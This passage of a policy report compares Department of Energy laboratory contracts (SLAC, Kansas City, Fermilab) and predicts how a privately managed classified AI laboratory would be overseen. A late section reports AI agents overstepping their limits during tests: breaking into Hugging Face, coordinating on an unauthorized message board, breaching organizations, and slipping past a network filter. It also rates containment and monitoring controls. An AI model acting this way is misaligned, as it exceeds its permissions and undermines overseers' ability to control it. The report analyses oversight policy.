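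The other protection applies when someone proposes to change the contract. The head of the site office and SLAC must first analyze whether the change fits the contract's aims, which include specifying what SLAC should achieve and saying as little as possible about how. The contracting officer then decides. This protection is weaker than the board at Kansas City, because SLAC can argue against a change but cannot reject it.

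The parties also skip the full analysis for changes required by laws, executive orders or binding White House policy, and check only whether the change is mandatory and applies to SLAC. The conference rules of 2011 and 2012 came from such sources, so this clause would probably not have blocked them.

The fee changed less than the rules. SLAC's current contract offers Stanford a fee of up to $5.335 million a year, a little over 1 percent of the contract's value in fiscal 2016. The whole fee depends on the department's yearly evaluation, which the department kept even though this contract was supposed to carry out the 2015 Commission's ideas.

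In 2019, the last year of the trial, the department also granted Stanford a permanent variance from parts of the federal workplace safety regulation. SLAC's construction subcontractors knew California's safety rules but not the department's, and the variance let Stanford follow the state's rules and its own safety program instead. The department kept the power to enforce them.

The arrangement has had mixed results. In early 2026, at the site office's request, the department's independent assessment office examined how SLAC plans hazardous work. Inspectors watched 86 work activities, and the Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Work Planning and Control* (2026) judged the safety program generally adequate. But SLAC had no formal process for revising and reapproving documents that describe a job's hazards. On one construction project, four such documents did not properly record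 radiation hazards. A manager added a vague handwritten note, and the people who had approved the originals never reviewed the change. Inspectors also found weaknesses in Stanford's assurance system, including in how often SLAC assessed its own work planning.

The new contract still required the process that SLAC lacked, so these problems do not show that the contract made SLAC less safe. It is also a good sign that the site office requested the assessment, because a contract that removes advance approvals depends on federal officials being willing to ask for outside inspections.

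### The Fermilab pilot

Moniz called the SLAC contract revolutionary and tried an "evolutionary" alternative at Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago. The department kept Fermilab's existing contract but relaxed about half a dozen requirements that contractors found especially burdensome. Both the department and the laboratory declined to tell Physics Today which requirements these were.

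This is much faster than a ten-month negotiation, and other laboratories could copy it one requirement at a time. But relief that is not in the contract is easy to withdraw, because a new site manager can start enforcing the written requirement again if it still applies. A cautious contractor might also keep complying while the requirement isn't enforced. At SLAC, both sides had to agree to the tailored terms, and anyone who wants to change them must at least explain why.

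It is unclear how long the Fermilab pilot lasted or what it achieved. The Department of Energy's *WPC Assessment at Fermi National Accelerator Lab* (2019), a safety review from the period, does not answer either question. It found that the contractor had no program for assessing workers' exposure to workplace hazards and had not evaluated its own work planning. Seven years later, inspectors found that SLAC also lacked a formal baseline assessment of exposure. The two laboratories had very different contracts, so the contract is probably not the main reason for this weakness.

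### Whether other laboratories followed SLAC

Moniz required the SLAC contract to be a model for other laboratories, including the weapons laboratories. Madia thought it would transfer easily to laboratories without weapons work, nuclear materials or classified operations. Physics Today noted that Lawrence Berkeley, where Golan was also the site manager, fit this description, but Golan would not comment. Madia expected larger laboratories such as Oak Ridge and Argonne to take longer and the weapons laboratories to come last.

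The Inspector General was more cautious in 2020, giving no assurance that the same reforms would work elsewhere, because each site had its own culture, leadership and oversight structure. It wanted a careful review at any site that planned to adopt a new contract. There is no available evidence that another laboratory has adopted the whole SLAC contract, but the lack of a prominent announcement is weak evidence that none has, since site offices can make similar changes clause by clause.

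The Office of Science has also returned authority by delegating some project approvals to laboratory directors, who work for the contractors, according to a GAO finding reported by Legis1. NNSA was still preparing guidance on changes to its independent project reviews. GAO thought it was too early to judge the effects, but warned that less independent oversight could make it harder to detect rising costs and delays early.

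### The conditions of success

Kansas City and SLAC had several advantages in common:

| Condition | Kansas City | SLAC |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | No nuclear facilities | Radiation, lasers and chemicals, but no weapons work |
| Parent's own business | Manufacturing | University research |
| Time with the same contractor | Since 1949, through mergers | Since 1962 |
| Federal site manager | Had clear authority from NNSA's administrator | Supported the reform |
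| Political backing | NNSA's administrator | Secretary of Energy |

Low hazard made the reforms easier to approve, but it cannot have been enough on its own. Several other Office of Science laboratories did work similar to SLAC's but did not become the pilot site. Even at Kansas City, field office staff at first resisted giving up compliance checks.

The parent's experience seems more important, because the reforms replaced federal procedures with the parent's. Honeywell already had quality systems for making aerospace parts, and Stanford already hired scientists and bought research equipment. A parent without suitable procedures would have to write new ones, and federal officials would have no record by which to judge them.

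The site manager mattered because site offices have a lot of discretion. Budil said that contracting officers at the sites often won disagreements with headquarters. A reform ordered by the Secretary could therefore still fail at a particular laboratory. Political backing was probably most useful at the start, since the SLAC terms survived after Moniz left.

At Kansas City, the field office and the contractor had built trust over many years before 2007. Golan said that the SLAC contract recorded many changes that were already under way. In both cases, the new contract may have been more a result of a good relationship than a cause of it. If so, copying the text to a laboratory where the two sides distrust each other would achieve much less.

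Replacing a contractor can also remove this advantage. NNSA brought new contractors to Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia between 2006 and 2018, and each had to earn its overseers' trust. But long tenure does not guarantee trust. The University of California had run Los Alamos for about sixty years when the government put the contract out to competition.

Researchers benefit from returned authority only if the contractor uses it well. Staff at the weapons laboratories told the National Academies that rules on travel, visitors, experiments and purchases took time from their technical work, and they often could not tell who had made them. Some of the rules came from the contractor's own managers, possibly because they felt pressure from NNSA. A new contract would not remove those rules unless the managers also believed the department would tolerate a mistake.

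### Classified research

Kansas City shows that a site doing classified work can receive a lot of freedom. Its freedom went further than the 2015 Commission later advised, since the Commission limited the use of outside standards to work that was both unclassified and low-hazard. But the plant makes parts to a specification. NNSA can measure a finished part and reject it if it is wrong, so it has less need to supervise how the contractor made it. Overseers can rarely check research so simply.

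SLAC received its freedom for open research. Its contract states that Stanford "conducts only public domain fundamental research" and protects scientists' right to publish. Outside scientists can therefore examine the results, which gives the department a check on quality that it does not have to perform itself. Far fewer people can examine the results of classified research.

Sandia came closest to combining the two. In 2010, NNSA told it to adopt the Kansas City reforms for non-nuclear activities, which would have included a great deal of classified research and engineering. But the contract that Honeywell won in 2016 reflected little of this effort and kept the existing number of orders. NNSA's simplified policy on classified information also applied to the weapons laboratories, but the agency began to withdraw it after a break-in at a uranium plant.

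The National Academies found that Los Alamos has had wide latitude over how to establish production of plutonium pits. This freedom over technical methods does not let the contractor replace the department's rules on security, purchasing or personnel, as the contractors at SLAC and Kansas City could in part.

According to Physics Today, operating contracts could be as short as 30 pages in the 1980s, compared with 600 or more in 2017. The weapons laboratories were already doing classified research under such short contracts, but they later lost much of the freedom those contracts gave them and have not regained it. Younger, whose own laboratory was about to get a new contractor, did not expect a full return to the terms of the 1950s, because the government now supervised nearly everything more closely.

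## What the record predicts for a privately managed classified AI laboratory

No privately managed classified AI laboratory existed in late 2026, but several people and official bodies had proposed something similar, and the department was already using private companies' models in its research. These arrangements differ in who would own the building, the computers and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model). Ownership matters because the department applied most of its controls on contractors through contracts to run government-owned sites.

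### Proposals and existing arrangements

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every cognitive task. The executive branch would get "broad multiyear contracting authority" to pay AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give AI equipment a DX rating, which obliges suppliers to fill an order ahead of ordinary ones. The recommendation does not specify an owner or manager. The plan to pay cloud companies suggests they would keep their own buildings and computers, but the government could also use such contracts to hire a firm to run a federal site.

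In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which checked his forecasts in May 2026, found that the AI companies had not voluntarily merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, for such a project. In a voluntary merger, the companies would presumably bring their own models and staff, so its terms would decide who owned the model weights.

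Security is the main argument for involving the government at all. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report that found that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing model weights.

The department already has an AI program, the Genesis Mission, but it is not a laboratory. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) requires the Secretary of Energy to establish and operate a computing platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with secure commercial cloud services. The order leaves the Secretary to write the policies on who owns and licenses what the mission produces. By October 2026, the mission had 297 projects in its first-year cohort, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

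Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia as partners in the mission, and reports that the hoped-for speed of discovery depends on access to the large technology companies' AI supercomputers. NNSA's part of the mission includes classified AI development, according to Jamison's *The Genesis Mission* (2026). ExecutiveGov reports that the department has also asked industry and universities for advice on building open-weight models, which would have no secret weights to protect because anyone could download them.

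Commercial models have also reached the weapons laboratories. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI Leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced that the company would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers at all three weapons laboratories. OpenAI presumably kept ownership of the model's weights, as a software company does when it licenses a program.

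| Arrangement | Building and computers | Model weights | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 proposal to Congress | Unspecified, possibly the companies' | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Aschenbrenner's project | Would depend on the merger | Would depend on the merger | Government-led, with the companies' staff |
| Genesis Mission | Government laboratories and companies' data centers | Left to the Secretary's policies | Energy Secretary, with laboratories and partner companies |
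| OpenAI's model at Los Alamos | Government | Probably OpenAI | The laboratory's contractor |

The predictions below assume that an AI firm runs a government-owned site with government-owned computers under an operating contract, which would be the closest match to a national laboratory. All are inferences from nuclear and scientific laboratories, and some have much better support than others.

### Rules for classified work

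An AI laboratory that uses classified systems would probably get less relief from federal rules than most other laboratories. The evidence for this is strong, because officials have repeatedly treated security as an exception. The 2015 Commission excluded classified work from its proposal to replace departmental rules, and NNSA withdrew its simplified security policies after the Y-12 break-in. When the department revised its directives in August 2026, it promised to keep its security standards.

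Having no nuclear material would spare an AI laboratory fewer requirements than one might expect. Of the 91 burdensome requirements that NNSA listed in 2019, the National Academies count 33 on security, ten on personnel and six on cybersecurity or information technology. These 49, more than half the total, cover areas that would matter at least as much at an AI laboratory. Only 20 concerned safety or the environment. Sandia is a better guide than Los Alamos because it was subject to many directives despite having almost no nuclear structures.

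A new AI laboratory might therefore never have much autonomy. The wartime contractors started with short contracts and accumulated rules over decades, but a firm that signed the department's usual contract today would take on dozens of directives at once.

Kansas City is the main counterexample because it did classified work under much looser terms, but the parts it made were easier to check than research is. An AI firm could reasonably expect similar freedom in purchasing or payroll, but would have a harder time getting it for its research.

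Personnel rules could hamper the laboratory most. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for strict security at AI companies, quotes a senior researcher at a leading company who said that "well over 50%" of its researchers were foreign-born. It also reports that security professionals considered the process for granting Top Secret clearances too slow. The estimate comes from one unnamed person, but even if the true figure were a third, the company would have to exclude many of its researchers or wait for their clearances. The paper proposes expanding a program that already gives some foreign staff at the national laboratories limited access to classified information. It accepts that vetting and monitoring slow research down, but argues that the added security is worth the delay.

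### One firm's failure and everyone's rules

If the government had several AI contractors, a serious failure at one would probably lead to new rules for the others. The evidence for this is moderate. Issuing an order to every contractor would be the easiest way to answer Congress, as it was after the Los Alamos incidents. But past responses varied in scope. The measures of 1999 and 2000 covered even unclassified laboratories, while after the Y-12 break-in NNSA began by assessing its other sites.

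This mechanism weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose five contractors each have an independent 10 percent chance of a serious incident in a given year. The chance that at least one has an incident, bringing new rules for all five, is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If one firm spends heavily and halves its own risk, that chance falls only to 38 percent. The firm still has good reasons to avoid an incident of its own, but it can do little to avoid the new rules.

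*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, gives several tests for a good policy, including that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories. A rule imposed on every firm because of one firm's failure could easily fail that test.

However, a general rule might be more justified for AI companies than it was for the national laboratories. AI developers share many weaknesses because they depend on much of the same open-source software, which *America's Superintelligence Project* describes as insecure. A flaw that an intruder exploited at one company could well exist at the rest, whereas an unclassified accelerator laboratory did not share the weaknesses of a weapons laboratory's disk inventory.

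A firm could not escape government control by staying outside the contract system. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, describes how the government forced Anthropic to shut down Fable 5, a leading commercial model, in June 2026. The government's concern was domestic cybersecurity, but it used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. Allied countries lost access as a side effect. Leicht's piece is commentary by a critic of the decision, but the episode shows that the government can impose a broad measure on a model it doesn't own.

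### A $10 billion laboratory's budget

If the laboratory cost $10 billion a year, Congress would watch it closely, because that is more than the three weapons laboratories together received in fiscal 2014, before adjusting for inflation.

Yearly appropriations would probably divide the laboratory's budget into small categories and make the total uncertain. The evidence for this is fairly strong, because the Genesis Mission has already had some of these problems. The White House requested $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers of Congress rejected the request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft offered at most about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work, spread over three offices. The fiscal year began in October, but the department was still operating at the previous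 year's funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on December 11.

The $10 billion laboratory would need more than 21 times the Senate's figure, and other programs would compete for the money. Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, was already disputing reports that his office was diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

The department would then add divisions of its own. If it split $10 billion into 1,278 control points, the number the 2015 Commission counted for weapons funding in 2014, each would average $7.8 million. A $250 million computer order would draw on about 32 of them. The department would presumably create a larger category for computing, so the calculation illustrates how badly the old budget structure would fit and is not a forecast. The divisions would cause trouble when the laboratory wanted to move money from,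 say, buying chips to hiring people, and had to ask permission.

The multiyear contracts in the 2024 proposal would help with planning, but Congress would still have to provide the money. Private contributions could reduce that dependence on Congress. FedScoop reports that industry had committed $2.5 billion to Genesis in computing, model access and similar forms. But a laboratory that relied on donated computing would be more exposed to its donors' decisions.

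### Approvals and a four-month doubling time

Suppose the laboratory spends half its budget on computing, in 20 equal orders of $250 million each. Stanford may approve SLAC's subcontracts by itself only up to $25 million, a tenth of that amount. Even under the most generous terms the department has given a research laboratory, every order would need federal approval.

Physics Today reported that federal approvals at SLAC had often taken weeks or months, even for orders much smaller than $250 million. An order of that size would surely go to headquarters, and staff at NNSA's sites told the National Academies that they expected considerable delay whenever a decision went there.

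AI capabilities change quickly by comparison. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. Fist and colleagues give slower rates of seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity. If capability doubles every *d* months, a delay of *t* months corresponds to growth by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). The table applies this to delays from the department's own history:

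| Delay | Growth if doubling takes four months | Growth if doubling takes seven months |
|---|---|---|
| One month, for a quick approval | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Three months, for a slow approval | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| About five months, to write a departmental order | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Ten months, to negotiate the SLAC contract | 5.7 times | 2.7 times |

These figures show how far the field could move during a delay, but they don't measure how much research the laboratory would lose, because its staff could keep working on the computers they had. If chips took a year to arrive, a three-month approval would lengthen the wait to 15 months, and a DX rating might save more time than a faster approval. The laboratory could also submit its orders early so that approvals overlapped with other work.

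Delays would do the most harm to decisions that managers could not plan for, such as moving thousands of chips to a promising new method or replacing a supplier. Managers who expected slow approvals would have reason to order too much equipment in advance, or to describe their plans so vaguely that any change would fit, and either practice would make the laboratory harder to oversee.

The delay for new rules may be the more serious one. If an order on AI agents takes five months to write and then has to be added to each contract, the agents it describes could be obsolete by the time it takes effect. Detailed technical rules would become outdated soonest. A rule that agents must not reach outside networks would stay useful much longer than one that named a particular filter.

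The evidence is strong that approvals would be slow, but weaker that they would get slower over time. The number of federal offices with a say and their habit of adding safety margins are reasons to expect worsening delays. But the department eventually relaxed its conference rules and gave up many approvals at SLAC, so worsening delays aren't inevitable.

### A fee worth two days' revenue

In the Commission's figures, the weapons laboratories' fees ranged from 1.56 percent of the budget at Sandia to 3.83 percent at Livermore. At those rates, the contractor for a laboratory with a $10 billion annual budget would earn between $156 million and $383 million a year. The real fee could be lower, because the department's formula leaves out part of the cost of subcontracts, and this laboratory would buy a great deal of equipment.

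Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) cites one unnamed source who put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. That is about $178 million a day, so even the higher fee equaled little more than two days' revenue.

Comparing a fee with revenue understates the fee's value to the contractor, because the government reimburses the contractor's costs and most of the fee is profit. But even if a company with $65 billion in revenue kept only a tenth of it as profit, the higher fee would equal about 6 percent of that profit.

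The fee would therefore be a weak way to influence the firm. If NNSA cut it by 90 percent, as it did at Los Alamos, the firm would lose at most $345 million. The firm would probably care more about losing its reputation, its access to classified work or its best researchers. Firms might accept a small fee out of patriotism or to gain influence, much as universities ran laboratories for prestige.

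An award fee could still cause some box-checking inside the laboratory if managers' bonuses depended on it. The government could end up with an award fee that creates paperwork but gives it very little leverage.

### Where the analogy may fail

A developer's own data center that also served commercial customers would not qualify for an operating contract. The government would have to buy the work through another kind of contract, and the department's directives would apply only if officials wrote them into it. The predictions about directives would then be much weaker. The predictions about security rules would weaken less, because any contract for classified work has to protect secrets.

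FFRDC status would be awkward too, because a company that sells AI models can hardly give the government disinterested advice about AI. The usual answer is a separate subsidiary, but this would work poorly if its researchers moved back to the parent. Researchers interviewed for *America's Superintelligence Project* thought one expert could explain a very valuable training method to another in ten minutes. The government could restrict such moves, but then fewer good people would volunteer for the laboratory.

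A firm with other customers could also refuse terms that a university or an engineering company would accept. When NNSA replaced the contractor at Los Alamos, the workforce, buildings and equipment stayed. If an AI firm owned the weights and lent its own employees, much of the laboratory could leave with the firm. Replacing the contractor was the government's strongest penalty at Los Alamos, but replacing an AI firm might hurt the government more than the firm. This is the best reason to expect an AI firm to keep more autonomy than the weapons laboratories did.

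However, a firm with the legal right to leave might not feel free to do so, because the government has ways of making it harder. It has already used export controls against a private model, and Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* describes a public dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department that revived talk of nationalization. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he did not think this likely on the current trajectory. By October 2026, some commentators were calling for nationalization outright, as in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026).

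War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* criticizes the nuclear comparison more generally, citing two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful, widely usable AI model. If a firm's classified and commercial models came from the same training run, a flaw that cleared staff found in one would probably exist in the other. Federal officials would then have a reason to supervise the commercial business as well. The weapons laboratories' contractors never faced this problem because the weapons had no commercial version.

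Another difference is that the national laboratories lost their autonomy over several decades, while an AI project might finish its most important work in a few years. A good initial contract could last that long, since even the SLAC reforms outlived the Secretary who started them. But rapid progress and frequent incidents could also squeeze decades of new rules into two or three years. The laboratories' history offers little evidence about which is more likely.

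The analogy is weakest on fees and on the government's ability to replace the contractor. It is stronger on classified work and on the spread of rules after an incident, because those depend mostly on how Congress and federal officials behave, and the same kind of people would face the same pressures.

### The case for close control

Supporters of close control have stronger evidence than they had a year earlier. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

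More than one company had this problem. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the breaches to misconfigured evaluations going back to April. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

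In some of these failures, as at Y-12, the people in charge believed a barrier was working when it wasn't. A firm's assurance that its agents are isolated would deserve no more automatic trust than the Y-12 contractor's reports on its cameras. The companies also have a commercial reason to move quickly, which a university running an accelerator mostly lacks.

The older complaint about human security has some support too. *America's Superintelligence Project* reports a former OpenAI researcher's claim that two serious flaws went unaddressed for months, one of which would have let any employee copy the company's model weights unnoticed. The claim is unconfirmed, but if it is accurate, an outside inspector with the power to demand repairs could have shortened the delay.

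So the incidents justify close control of something. They do not justify every control that the department applies to a weapons laboratory. The following ratings are judgments about how each control would work against agents that act without permission:

| Control | Effect on unauthorized actions by agents | Likely cost to research |
|---|---|---|
| No network route to the outside, with tests by outsiders | Strong against attacks on outside systems | High where work needs outside data or software |
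| Narrow permissions for each agent, with records it cannot alter | Strong | Moderate |
| Federal staff who can stop a run at once | Strong if they understand the records | Low unless they use the power often |
| Independent tests before agents receive powerful new tools | Partial, since tests can miss behavior | Moderate, at predictable times |
| Approval of individual purchases, salaries or trips | None | High in total |
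| Hundreds of budget control points | None | Moderate to high |
| A yearly rating on many administrative goals | Very little | Moderate |

Background checks address theft by people, though they would do nothing about AI agents. The case for approving purchases is stronger than its row in the table suggests, since a government worried about dangerous capabilities might want to limit the laboratory's computing power. But one yearly decision on total capacity would set that limit. Reviewing each order after that would mostly protect against waste and fraud, which auditors can check for later.

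A classified laboratory has one safety advantage. Agents on a network with no outside connection could not have attacked Hugging Face. They could still misuse whatever was inside the network, which at a weapons laboratory would include far more dangerous information. Secrecy would also reduce the number of outsiders who could find a mistake. METR could publish its findings about OpenAI's agents, but an investigator at a classified site might have to withhold findings from other developers with the same weakness.

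### Contract terms that fit the evidence

The best contract would be strict about a few dangerous activities and relaxed about ordinary administration. The 2004 review at Los Alamos used a workable method, sorting activities by risk and requiring federal approval only for the more hazardous ones. For an AI laboratory, the high-risk list might include moving weights off the site, connecting agents to outside systems, and running agents with new offensive cyber abilities. The contract should state that federal staff may stop anything on that list, because the Y-12 officials who saw the broken equipment thought they could not intervene.

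Purchasing limits should grow with the budget. SLAC's $25 million limit was roughly 5 percent of its contract's yearly value, and the same share of a $10 billion budget would be about $500 million. All 20 computer orders in the example could then go ahead without prior approval, and federal auditors would examine them afterward. A bad order could waste 20 times as much money as at SLAC, so the auditors would need to start within weeks.

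Several other terms have support from the laboratories' experience:

- **A joint board that can reject new rules.** Kansas City had one. For an AI laboratory, its power should cover administrative rules and leave out the high-risk list.
- **Expiry dates.** Any rule that follows an incident elsewhere should lapse after a year unless officials show that this laboratory has the same weakness. The department's reviews of old orders were so often late that the expiry would have to be automatic.
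- **A fixed fee, with large deductions for concealment.** The deductions should be much smaller for problems that the firm reports itself.
- **One audit for each subject.** Kimberly Budil of the University of California told Physics Today that many of Livermore's audits were different groups looking at the same thing. She wanted the various auditors to agree on a single one.
- **Reviews by peers.** NNSA's sites have reviewed one another's governance, and the National Academies heard widespread reports that this was promising. But NNSA had no way to pass the main lessons on to other sites, and a group of AI contractors would need one.

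The history of the national laboratories does not show how to handle model weights, because their contractors did not bring the central piece of equipment with them. If the firm owns the weights, the government should at least have the right to keep using them for a fixed period after the firm leaves. Without that right, it could not credibly threaten to change contractors. In return, the firm would want a promise that the government will not give its weights to a competitor.

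Slow approvals harmed the laboratories, and automatically approving low-risk requests that officials haven't answered by a deadline is an attractive remedy. None of the reforms described earlier tested it, so the evidence for it is indirect, and officials facing a deadline might refuse more requests.

### Signs of erosion

Most of these terms could survive on paper while the laboratory lost its freedom in practice. An observer with access to the contract and some internal figures could watch for this by counting. The older laboratories provide rough points of comparison:

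| What to count | Point of comparison | Sign of erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Individual requirements in the contract | 41 directives at SLAC and 97 at Los Alamos in 2015 | A steady rise, even if the number of documents falls |
| New rules that the laboratory declines | 235 of 370 at Kansas City | Almost none |
| Days from a request to a decision | "Weeks or months" before SLAC's reform | A rising median, or more requests going to headquarters |
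| Budget control points for each line that Congress sets | About 18 for weapons funding in 2014 | A ratio that grows every year |
| Federal field staff per $1 billion | 36 to 39 in fiscal 2014 | Growth with no change in the laboratory's risks |
| Fee or rating that depends on administration | 35 percent for operations at Los Alamos in fiscal 2016, against 30 for the weapons mission | Administration outweighs research |
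| Serious problems that the laboratory reports before inspectors find them | No good figure | A falling share |

These counts of federal staff and reported problems can mislead. At the old staffing rate, a $10 billion laboratory would have 360 to 390 federal staff on site, which might be far too many for a few data centers or too few if most of the work were dangerous. A rise in reported problems can also be a good sign, as site staff at Argonne argued about the radiation violations there.

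Slower approvals would probably be the earliest warning. Officials can become slower and more cautious within weeks of an incident, without any change to the contract, while a new order takes months. The share of problems that the laboratory reports itself would be harder to measure but might matter more. If that share fell while approvals slowed, the laboratory and its overseers would probably be entering the cycle that the 2015 Commission found at the national laboratories, in which laboratories conceal problems and overseers tighten control.
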